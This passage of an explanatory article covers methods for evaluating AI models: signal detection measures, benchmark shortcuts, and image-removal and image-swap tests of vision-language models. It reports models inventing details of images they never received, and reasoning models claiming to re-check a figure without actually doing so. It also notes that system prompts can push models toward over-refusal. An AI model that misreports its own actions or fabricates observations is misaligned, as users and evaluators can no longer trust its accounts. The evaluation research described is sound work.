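A neutral threshold would lie halfway between the two averages, at d'/2. The criterion c is the distance of the actual threshold from that point, *k* − d'/2, and substituting the expressions above gives

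c = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5. The negative c means the respondent is biased towards answering yes.

The table compares five imaginary models on a long test with equal numbers of lamp and no-lamp pictures. The pair scores assume that the two answers in a pair are independent, except in the first row, where they are always the same.

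| Model | Hits | False alarms | Single items right | Pairs right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | not measurable | extremely negative |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Leans towards yes | 95% | 55% | 70% | 43% | 1.52 | −0.89 |
| Leans towards no | 45% | 5% | 70% | 43% | 1.52 | +0.89 |
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 70% | 49% | 1.05 | 0 |

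The last three models have the same accuracy, but the neutral one is the least sensitive. The other two would be more accurate than it if someone could correct their leaning. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) describes a real case in which models scored well on simple accuracy because they rejected false claims about films, but did badly on the true ones.

The distinction matters when someone changes a model or its instructions. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. As its title reports, system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, had more effect on the leaning. A tester who counted only refusals of unsafe requests could mistake a model that refuses more of everything for one that has become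 better at spotting danger. (*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two measures to whether a model acts when it should.)

A forced choice between two pictures takes the threshold out of the calculation. If one picture has a lamp and the other doesn't, a model with no preference for either position picks the one with more evidence. It is right whenever the lamp picture's evidence minus the other's is above zero. That difference has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so the proportion correct is *p* = Φ(d'/√2), and

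d' = √2 · z(*p*)

A model with a d' of 2 gets 92% right in this kind of forced choice, but at most 84% in a balanced yes/no test. A higher percentage under forced choice therefore doesn't by itself show greater sensitivity, and the tester has to convert both scores to d' to compare them.

The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare this correction with a common alternative that adjusts only rates of exactly 0 or 1. The log-linear correction was usually less biased, and its average estimate of d' was always too low. Both methods gave poor estimates when the simulated observer said yes to nearly everything.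 With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the alternative gave an average estimate of 0.56.

### When every answer is yes

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old and small vision-language model, is an extreme case. An experimenter showed it 39 pictures with a lamp and 39 without, and asked whether each had one. It answered yes every time. With the log-linear correction, the hit and false-alarm rates are both 39.5/40, or 98.75%, so d' is 0 and c is −2.24.

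That d' of 0 is no evidence that the model can't see lamps. A model with a d' of 2.5 and a false-alarm rate of 99% would produce these 78 answers about two times in three. A model with no sensitivity that says yes 99% of the time would produce them a little less than half the time. The test is saturated because nearly all the evidence lies above the model's threshold for saying yes, so the answers can't be used to measure how far apart the two kinds of picture are.

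The experimenter then asked the model to choose between an object in the picture and one that wasn't there, such as "a lamp or a dog", and asked each question in both orders. Scored by exact match, the model got 75 of 78 right (96.2%), which gives a d' of √2 · z(0.962), or about 2.5. In two of the three misses, the model answered "Dalmatian" for a dog, and counting those as right raises d' to about 3.2. Near the top of the scale, a couple of answers can change d' a lot. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had the same problem with a forced-choice test on which one model got 97.5% right.

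The 2.5 doesn't measure the model's sensitivity to lamps, though, because the model could have picked "dog" by recognising the dog, with no evidence either way about a lamp. The formula also assumes two separate stimuli, but each question here had one picture and two words, and the 78 answers came from only 39 pictures. If a run without the pictures showed that the model couldn't work out the answers from the words alone, the result would still show that it was using the pictures, which the yes/no test couldn't show.

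A tester can often still use the yes/no question by recording a graded score. If the model's probabilities are available, a good score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". For example, four pictures with a lamp might score 3.1, 2.6, 2.4 and 1.9, and four without a lamp might score 2.5, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.2. Every score is positive, so the model answers yes to all eight. But the lamp picture scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a lamp picture and a no-lamp picture.

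That proportion, 0.875, is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. Macmillan and Creelman (1996) explain in *Triangles in ROC space* that this area equals the proportion correct that an unbiased observer would get in a two-way forced choice, whatever the shape of the evidence curves. If the curves are normal, d' = √2 · z(AUROC), which is about 1.6 in this example.

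If the probabilities aren't available, the tester can ask for a rating, for example from 1 (certainly no lamp) to 6 (certainly a lamp). Each cut between neighbouring ratings gives one point on the curve. In pilot work by Laubrock, four commercial models judged whether chat messages came from a person or an AI, and none of them labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated the two kinds of message with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings gave an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34, which means it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI than the AI messages. A bias towards answering "human" can't explain this, because it would shift the ratings of all messages alike.

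A graded score doesn't guarantee a better result. In the LLaVA experiment, the average lean towards yes was almost the same whether the object was present or absent, so an ROC curve might also have shown little sensitivity on that question. If so, the problem would lie in how the model answers yes/no questions, since the forced-choice results suggest it had taken in the picture.

### What the formulas assume

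The simple d' formula assumes that both evidence curves are normal and equally wide. A tester can't check either assumption with one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Suppose the no-lamp curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the lamp curve has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives a d' of 1 with the threshold at 0 and a d' of 2 with the threshold at 2, though the curves haven't changed.

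Ratings or graded scores let the tester check the equal-width assumption. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, if the curves are normal, plotting z(*H*) against z(*F*) for several thresholds gives a straight line whose slope is the no-lamp standard deviation divided by the lamp one. A slope of 1 supports the assumption, which failed in all 42 of Cacioli's conditions, though those concerned confidence in factual answers. If the slope is far from 1, the AUROC is the safer number to report. Macmillan and Creelman showed that another measure, A', makes distributional assumptions of its own. Psychologists have often used it because it needs only one pair of rates and was thought to make no assumptions.

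The formulas also assume that the threshold stays constant during the test. It could shift if the model sees its earlier answers in a long conversation, so each item should be presented in a new conversation.

### How multiple choice misleads

Many published tests use multiple-choice questions that don't come in opposite-answer pairs, and a model can sometimes answer these without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It got 41% right on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with ten options per question, where guessing gets 10%. TruthfulQA v2 was cut to two options per question after testers found that picking the odd one out worked well, but the model still got 83% right.

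Foils written by language models seem to make this worse. The figure was 39% on the original MMLU, which has four options and draws on human exams, and 61% on an imitation whose questions and options all came from a language model.

These results show how well a model can pick the right answer from the options alone after being trained to do so. Without that training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options. A model that also sees the question may not use this shortcut at all. The 41% is therefore a reason to distrust the benchmark, but it doesn't show how any particular model got its score.

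The *Video-Index* audit by Song and colleagues used off-the-shelf models. Claude Opus 5 was shown only the answer options, and a simpler rule always chose the most common answer position. The better of the two scored significantly above chance on 78 of the 115 video benchmarks. On 17, it beat Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the video or came within five points of it. Adding the question text had the same effect on 13 more. Such text-based shortcuts, including answers to similar questions, were enough on 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% of those released since. Song and colleagues suggest that this is partly because language models are increasingly used to write questions. Builders of image benchmarks face the same problem and filter their questions for it. A matched pair blocks the shortcut because the same options appear twice with different right answers.

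The order of the options matters too. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions and counted how often a model did not give the same answer in every rotation. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20% of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, and Llama 3.1 8B on 55%. These are small models, but the effect is large enough to justify rotating options routinely.

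This instability may not show up in an overall score. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason first, its accuracy became nearly equal across the four answer positions, but it still changed its answer on 53% of questions. In the video audit, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy typically changed by only five points when the options were reordered, but its answer changed on 37% of questions.

An apparent position preference can also come from the questions. Hanna and Feng found 41 questions whose correct answer was a variant of "all of the above", and in 37 of them it came last. Without those 41 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on questions whose correct answer came last rose from 77.4% to 82.6%. Such options also make no sense after the answers are rotated, so it's best to leave them out.

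The wording of the options can even lead a model to the right answer after it has made a mistake. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models the same problems as multiple-choice questions and as calculations to carry out. When a model's calculation was far off, it often reached the same wrong number in its multiple-choice response and then chose the nearest option. In the clearest cases, the model stated that its result wasn't on the list. The multiple-choice format also made faulty answer keys harder to notice. Removing the problems with faulty keys raised the calculation scores by 6–18 points, but the multiple-choice scores by only 2–6.

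### Letting the model answer freely

Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. Rayeed and colleagues asked 18 models for the common names of organisms in photographs. On the same images, the average score was 64.5% when the models chose from four names and 3.9% when they were given no options. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but couldn't retrieve it. This may overstate what the models knew, because the wrong options were random members of the same biological class. A model that sees an owl and is offered one owl, a duck, a heron and a finch can choose correctly without knowing the species.

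Adding more options makes a lucky guess less likely, but the model still only has to recognize the right answer, not produce it. If the task is easy enough, the extra options also make little difference to the score. In the easier condition of *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.98% with four options and 98.98% with a hundred.

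Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a model answers without seeing any options and a second model, which has the correct answer, checks whether the response matches it. They tested several scoring methods on maths problems where software could check the answers exactly. They then measured each method's agreement with the software on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 even with a very small model doing the matching, while multiple choice scored 0.26. A much larger model that judged the answers without seeing the correct one scored 0.72. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to answer without options.

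It is less clear whether the format changes which model scores highest. Chandak and colleagues found that several models moved considerably in the rankings. But in *VIRA-Bench*'s free-response run, two models each scored about 12 points lower and kept the same pattern of strengths. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which compared six chatbots on one day's news questions, also found that the ranking held. These two comparisons covered too few models to assume that rankings generally hold.

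Answer matching needs questions with one right answer. Many multiple-choice questions don't make clear what sort of answer is expected without their options, and Chandak and colleagues cut their datasets by more than half when they removed unsuitable questions. They didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

The matcher can also make mistakes. When Hanna and Feng hid the options and matched answers by text similarity instead of with a language model, rotating the options could no longer affect the result, but accuracy fell sharply because the free answers often used different words from the options and the software couldn't match them.

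The right format depends on the claim. A forced choice with matched pairs directly tests whether a model can tell a room with a lamp from the same room without one. A free description may leave the lamp out even if the model can tell the two rooms apart. But testing whether the model can say what is in a room requires a free description, with no list to choose from.

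## Checking whether a model sees the image

Most evidence that models can see comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of pictures with questions and answers. To check a high score, a tester first measures the ablated-input baseline, which is the model's score without the pictures. If the model does worse without them, the tester can swap one picture for another and see whether the answers change to match. Making the two pictures more alike then shows how small a difference the model can detect.

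### Removing the image

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist, ten in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, birds, licence plates and circuit diagrams. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor showed any doubt. "Mirage" is the researchers' term for an answer based on a picture the model never received. Models produced mirages over 60% of the time on average when sent only the questions. Most did so 90–100% of the time when the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark testers often do.

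The invented details differed from model to model. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing slide as kidney, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and both gave textbook descriptions of the slide. In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image. It named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so the false premise came from the tester. But the same error could occur in a hospital if an upload failed and the software still listed the attachment.

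These rates measure only how often a model fails to point out that a picture is missing. To study how well models use pictures they do receive, Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models from late 2025 on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers divided accuracy without the pictures by accuracy with them and didn't first subtract what guessing would produce. Suppose a model gets 80% right on a yes/no benchmark with the pictures and 50% without them, by guessing at random. By this measure it keeps 62.5% of its accuracy, even though it is only guessing. With five options per question, guessing would keep only 25%. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes/no questions about radiology images. Asadi and colleagues also report that every model's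 accuracy without the pictures was larger than the amount the pictures added. On a yes/no benchmark this is nearly guaranteed, since guessing gives 50% and the pictures can add at most another 50 percentage points.

Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing gives a fairer figure. Asadi and colleagues don't do this, but they publish the necessary counts for MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their numbers.

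| Model | Right without images | Right with images | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The questions do give away a good deal. But Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with the pictures, and about three quarters of what it achieved beyond guessing depended on them. (The correction assumes that a model always picks an option. If Gemini 3 Pro sometimes declined to answer without a picture, the text may have been more useful than the 25% suggests.)

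The clearest evidence that a model can answer a benchmark's image questions without seeing the images comes from a text-only model. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions with the X-rays removed. On unseen test questions, it outscored all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

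This model is unsuitable for reading X-rays because it would give the same answer to the same question whichever patient's X-ray came with it. It would score 0% on matched pairs of X-rays. It had learned the habits of the people and programs that wrote the questions by training on 100,000 of them, practice the radiologists presumably hadn't had. The result discredits the benchmark as a test of vision, but other models could still have used the X-rays to get their scores. A smaller finding suggests that models also pick up such habits without special training. Gemini 3 Pro did better on two medical benchmarks without images when the prompt included the benchmark's name.

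#### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the picture, people who build benchmarks often tell a model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method undercounts such questions. On all three benchmarks they tried, GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it to guess than when they left out the picture without mentioning it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse when told to guess in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

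They suggest that when a model assumes a picture is there, it invents a plausible one and draws on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. That may be right, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. The instruction to guess also asked the model to write down its reasons, and a model told that the picture is missing may try less hard or decline more often. The comparison used only one model and one wording.

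The wording of the prompt affects a model's baseline score without the visual input, so a tester should also run the baseline without warning the model that information may be missing. Guo and colleagues, for example, told GPT-6 Astra to admit when it had too little information, so its score of 6.6% without the pictures and clips may be lower than it would have been without that instruction.

#### Filtering a benchmark

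Asadi and colleagues propose a filter for existing benchmarks called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without pictures. The tester then drops each question that any model got right, and scores the models on the remaining questions with the pictures restored. The researchers applied the filter to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Benchmark | Questions | Left after filtering | Scores on all questions | Scores on those left |
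|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5–68.8% | 15.4–23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5–77.8% | 39.1–52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 68.0–81.0% | 67.1–72.8% |

Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as a verdict on any one benchmark, and the removal of three quarters of the questions doesn't mean that all of them were faulty. A calculation that they don't include shows how much of the loss could be due to luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that all three miss is 0.8³, or about 51%. Guessing alone would therefore remove about 49% of the questions, however good they were. Adding more models would remove still more.

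The models removed 77% of MicroVQA, so they were doing better than guessing, but their correct answers overlapped little more than chance would predict. If each model's correct answers had been independent of the others', about 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did. If the text had revealed the answers to a particular group of questions, the three models should have succeeded on the same ones, and more of the rest would have survived. It seems more likely that the text helped a little on many questions, perhaps by ruling out an option or two, and that the models then guessed correctly by luck. On MMMU-Pro, the same calculation predicts 251 survivors, but 428 survived, so the models tended to succeed on the same questions, as they would if answers had leaked or the models shared shortcuts.

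The scores on the filtered MicroVQA are close to the 20% expected from guessing, and with only 240 questions a guesser would usually score between 15% and 25%. These scores don't show that the models can't read microscope images, because the filter removed most of the questions on which the images had helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly with the images and 456 without, a net gain of 185. Only about 37 of its correct answers were on the remaining questions, so roughly four fifths of the gain came on questions that the filter removed because one of the other two models had answered them correctly without the images. The remaining questions probably also include many whose wording points to a wrong answer.

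MMMU-Pro gives the opposite result, which is the paper's best evidence that these models use images. All three models missed all 428 remaining questions without the pictures but got 67–73% right with them. Guessing among four options would get 25%.

Asadi and colleagues note that the filter changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks, but the two models that traded places ended only 2.0 points apart on one benchmark (about ten questions) and 1.1 on the other (about five). They say the filtered scores are good only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. It's usually simpler to keep every question and report the scores with and without pictures side by side, and they recommend measuring this difference too.

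### Swapping the image

A model's behaviour when it gets no picture may not carry over to normal use, because the situation is unusual. A swap test always gives the model a picture and changes only the content. The simplest version shows a matched pair of pictures in two separate conversations. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, swapped the picture in the middle of an answer to test a particular self-description. Models that reason about a picture often write something like "let me check the figure again", but it isn't obvious that they then check it.

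VisualSwap uses 800 pairs of pictures based on four existing benchmarks of mathematical and academic questions. The two pictures in a pair look much alike, and the same question makes sense for both but has a different right answer for each. A model first answers the question about one picture and writes out its reasoning. The researchers then add a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replace the picture with its partner, and let the model continue. If the model really looks again, it should get the new answer right about as often as it does when it sees the new picture from the start.

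None of the 15 models came close to that. Their drops ranged from 17.9 to 60.3 percentage points. The table shows five models that come in both an instruction-tuned version, which developers trained to respond to requests, and a reasoning version, which they trained to write out long reasoning before answering.

| Model | Instruction-tuned, normal → swapped | Reasoning, normal → swapped | Reasoning drop ÷ instruction-tuned drop |
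|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 76.0% → 36.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 84.9% → 36.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 88.8% → 34.1% | 2.7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3% → 29.0% | 79.9% → 19.6% | 1.8 |
| Kimi-VL | 48.4% → 21.4% | 69.8% → 27.4% | 1.6 |

Shi and colleagues describe the reasoning models as nearly three times as vulnerable. The ratio is that high for the larger Qwen3-VL models, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.7 across all their comparisons. Part of the difference is also because the reasoning models had more accuracy to lose. Kimi-VL's reasoning version lost more accuracy than its instruction-tuned version but was still more accurate after the swap.

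The length of the first answer may explain much of the rest. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of that answer before swapping the picture. Reasoning models write more, so when the picture changes, their context already contains a long description of the old one. Larger models did no better. The biggest reasoning model in the table lost 54.6 points, compared with 39.4 for the smallest Qwen3-VL.

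Checking a figure again is meant to catch mistakes in the first reading, and a model that relies on what it has already written will repeat them. The test is therefore fair, even though pictures don't normally change while someone is answering a question about them and such a model usually loses nothing by relying on its notes. When it writes "let me check the figure again", it is reporting an action that had little effect. The result didn't depend on the researchers inserting these phrases. The reasoning versions of two Qwen3-VL models wrote them unprompted in 93% and 97% of their answers, and when the researchers swapped the picture at those points instead, both models got about 35% right.

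The models could see the new pictures. Their scores on the two sets of pictures, shown separately, never differed by more than 6.3 points. When the user sent a separate message asking for another look, the largest reasoning model's score rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, nearly its normal score, and the smallest's rose from 36.6% to 67.5%. VisualSwap therefore shows that a model that says it is checking a picture won't necessarily catch an error, even when it has the capacity to. A user can get a more reliable second look by asking for it in a new message, or better still in a new conversation, where the model has no first answer to copy.

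Shi and colleagues use attention to explain why the user's message works when the model's own line doesn't. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. In one layer of the largest reasoning model, attention to the picture rose by 1.07 on their scale after the model's own line and by 2.21 after a user's message. I find this less convincing than it first appears, because attention started lower in the second case. It ended at 2.41 after the model's own line and 2.85 after the user's message, and in another layer it ended at about 1.2 in both cases. These differences are small compared with the 51-point gap in accuracy.

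Their experiment on the smallest model is stronger evidence. Doubling the attention weights on the picture after the swap raised the reasoning version's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. That closes a little under half the gap to its normal score, so low attention to the picture seems to be one cause among others.

A swap needs its own controls, because replacing a picture could disturb a model in ways unrelated to the picture's content. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a good set for a counting task in which the researchers replace the model's stored internal representation of the picture. One run uses a representation computed from the same picture, which should change nothing. Another uses a picture with the same count but a new colour on an irrelevant object. Two more use pictures with different correct counts. A model whose answers depend on the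 relevant part of the picture should change its answer only in the last two runs, each time to the correct count. The same four runs would also work by swapping the pictures themselves, which requires no access to the model's internals.

VisualSwap needs some access to the model, since the tester has to insert text into an unfinished answer and change the image behind it. Shi and colleagues couldn't do this with closed models, so their results come from open models that are weaker than today's leading ones. It isn't known how often a model like GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 looks at the image again when it writes that it will.

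### Testing fine distinctions

A model can pass both checks and still see little. If the two pictures differ greatly, a rough impression is enough to tell them apart. Further tests are needed to find how small a difference the model can detect, and over what range of pictures.

Two earlier papers made this question popular, and people still quote them as if they described current models. In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues published *Vision language models are blind*, with a set of simple tasks called BlindTest. The tasks included deciding whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, and naming the letter in a word that has a ring drawn round it. Four leading models of the time got about 58% right on average. The models did far better when the shapes were well apart, so "blind" was too strong even then. They could see circles, but they couldn't reliably tell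 a small gap from a small overlap. (The researchers also found that the necessary information was present in the part of the model that processes images, a kind of result that needs separate treatment.)

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues changed familiar things slightly, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked models to count. Average accuracy was about 17%. The test is useful because a model that ignores the picture and answers from memory will get normal logos right but altered ones wrong.

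Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the percentages are out of date, but the methods are still current. A November 2026 test about wild animals combines them by requiring models to make a fine distinction when the obvious cue is misleading.

#### The same animal or a different one

Biologists identify individual zebras by their stripes and leopards by their spots. Rayeed and colleagues based the same-animal test in their Bio-VQA benchmark on this practice. The test uses pairs of photographs of whale sharks, belugas, hyenas, leopards and Grevy's zebras, and half of the pairs show the same individual. The researchers used an image-comparison model to measure how alike the photographs were, and made three kinds of pairs, with 1,000 of each kind per species.

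In the easy pairs, photographs of the same animal look very similar, often because they were taken seconds apart, and photographs of different animals look very different. The researchers chose the random pairs without regard to appearance. In the hard pairs, photographs of the same animal look different, while photographs of different animals share a pose, background and lighting, so only the markings show whether two photographs are of the same animal.

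On random pairs, the 18 models averaged a d' of 0.40 and 56% correct. The best model reached a d' of 0.70 and 64% correct. On the hard pairs, the 17 models that did worse than chance had a d' between −0.09 and −0.93. A negative d' means a model answered "same" more often for different animals than for the same one. The models also had a general bias towards answering "same", which grew stronger as the pairs got harder.

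The models may even have detected some of the markings but given them less weight than the overall appearance. The random pairs are a better test of whether a model can recognise individuals, because the researchers didn't choose them to be difficult. On those pairs, the models showed a slight ability to do so.

Rayeed and colleagues didn't test people, so there is no human score for comparison, but they did run MegaDescriptor, a system built to recognise individual animals, on the zebras. Its d' was 2.06 on easy pairs and 0.73 on random ones, compared with averages of 1.35 and 0.39 for the vision-language models. On the hard pairs, its d' was −0.97, as bad as the worst vision-language model. Since a purpose-built system also failed the hard pairs, the reliance on resemblance that this failure shows isn't limited to models that write text.

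Other parts of Bio-VQA show how much a model's ability can depend on what is in the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B counted exactly in 94.9% of pictures containing two to ten everyday objects, but in only 41.7% of pictures containing two to ten animals. A claim that it "can count up to ten" would be true for the everyday objects but not for the animals.

In another task, models had to measure beetles in photographs that included a scale bar. Giving one fixed size for each kind of measurement, without using the picture, gets within 20% of the true value 41% of the time. Fifteen of the 18 models did worse than that. They gave sensible sizes in the right units, so a single answer would probably have looked like a real measurement. But the sizes varied too little from beetle to beetle, and Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling a typical size instead of reading the scale bar.

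The models also had trouble telling left from right. When they correctly named a marked part of a bird, 17 of the 18 models did no better than chance at saying which side it was on. The exception, Molmo 2-8B, was the only model its developers had trained to point at things in pictures. That suggests the weakness comes from training and could be fixed, though a single model is weak evidence.

All 18 models were open, had at most 38 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the leading models can do.

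### What current models see

The leading models of late 2026 see pictures, in the sense that their answers about a wide range of everyday scenes depend on what the pictures show. They can read signs and charts, name colours and shapes, and follow a line through a tangle most of the time. They are unreliable at counting many objects, judging depth, and noticing anything unexpected.

The best evidence for the first part comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each original question had caused an error in at least one of five models from the first half of 2026, so the set leans towards things models get wrong. Even so, the five best of the 18 models tested got 96–98% right on a single try.

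Some of the questions have no picture. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, gives the number with pictures as 316, or 58%. This sets a lower limit on a model's accuracy on the questions with pictures. If a model gets 96% of all the questions right and every error is on a question with a picture, it still gets about 93% of those questions right. A model that scores this well, on questions chosen because they had caused trouble, isn't guessing at what the pictures show.

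Kelly and colleagues focused more on consistency. They arranged the questions in 136 families of four close variants, and a model passed a family only if it got all four right on each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best models passed 85.8% of the families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only about 61% of families would pass. The errors must therefore cluster in particular families, which makes them look more like specific weaknesses than random slips.

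Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. Rojas's breakdown of these includes misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all errors) and miscounting (23%). Pictures appear in 58% of the questions. If perception errors occur only on those questions, they produced at least about twice as many errors each as the text-only ones. Extra reasoning, which can't supply a detail that the model misread at the start, also helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text.

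People make mistakes on these questions too. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models' scores (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The article gives no figure for how consistently people answer, so we can't tell from it whether a person would pass more than 86% of families. It also shows that models with similar reputations differ a good deal, with GPT-6.2 Astra passing 92.4% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 passing 73.7%.

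A harder set of questions shows the weak spots in more detail. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that models found too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%. Counting a question as right if the model answered it correctly at least once in three tries raises the score, while removing the easy questions lowers it. The total therefore doesn't show how often a model misreads an ordinary picture, and the differences between kinds of question are more useful.

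| Kind of question | GPT-6 Astra, right at least once in three tries |
|---|---|
| Recognising differences in a grid | 92.6% |
| Recognising shapes | 89.9% |
| Following a line | 84.0% |
| Recognising mirror images | 79.7% |
| Reading charts | 78.7% |
| Judging orientation or another viewpoint | 56.5% |
| Reading exactly what a text contains | 45.3% |
| Counting | 27.5% |

Following a line is close to what BlindTest tested in 2024, and 84% on questions screened to be hard is a clear advance, though judging from the percentages, this row seems to cover only 25 questions. No model did better than 27.5% on counting. Some of these questions are tedious even for a person. In one, 106 rings had the right colour, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries. Answers that vary so much show that it wasn't counting reliably, even though the models' written reasoning on this question described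 a careful count using coordinates.

The low score for reading text may surprise anyone who has seen a model transcribe a page. One question showed a speech bubble containing the misspelt word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models all read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. Models two generations earlier made the same kind of error with the four-striped logo. The models can read, but they may report the expected word when the letters conflict with it. Su and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't measure how common it is. A tester who needs exact transcription, say of serial numbers or a child's spelling, should include items where the likely reading is wrong.

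Models also judge depth poorly, which matters more as they begin to operate computers and robots. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive puzzles in which they had to act on three-dimensional scenes shown on a flat screen. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. The models clicked and dragged where they intended, but misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of all failures, and misjudging depth was the most common cause for every model. Seeing the result of a move didn't fix the problem, because the models often misread that image too.

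## Checking whether a model keeps track of a state

A state is whatever has to stay fixed, or change only according to rules, during a conversation. It might be a number a player has picked, the contents of a box, or a driver's position on a map. If a model keeps track of a state, all its answers fit that state. A tester can therefore check the answers against one another, sometimes without knowing what the state is.

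### The number game

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. Once the conversation contained the model's statement that it had chosen a number, the researchers asked about a single value, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They asked about each of the ten values in 200 separate runs.

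Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 10 before it gets the question and then answers honestly. Let P(*i*) be the probability that it picks *i*. When asked whether it picked *i*, it says yes exactly when it did, so the probability of a yes is also P(*i*). The model always picks exactly one number, so P(1) + P(2) + … + P(10) = 1. The ten probabilities of a yes must therefore sum to 1, even if the model picks some numbers more often than others or picks a different number in every run.

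The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave these answers.

| Value asked about | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers in 200 runs | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

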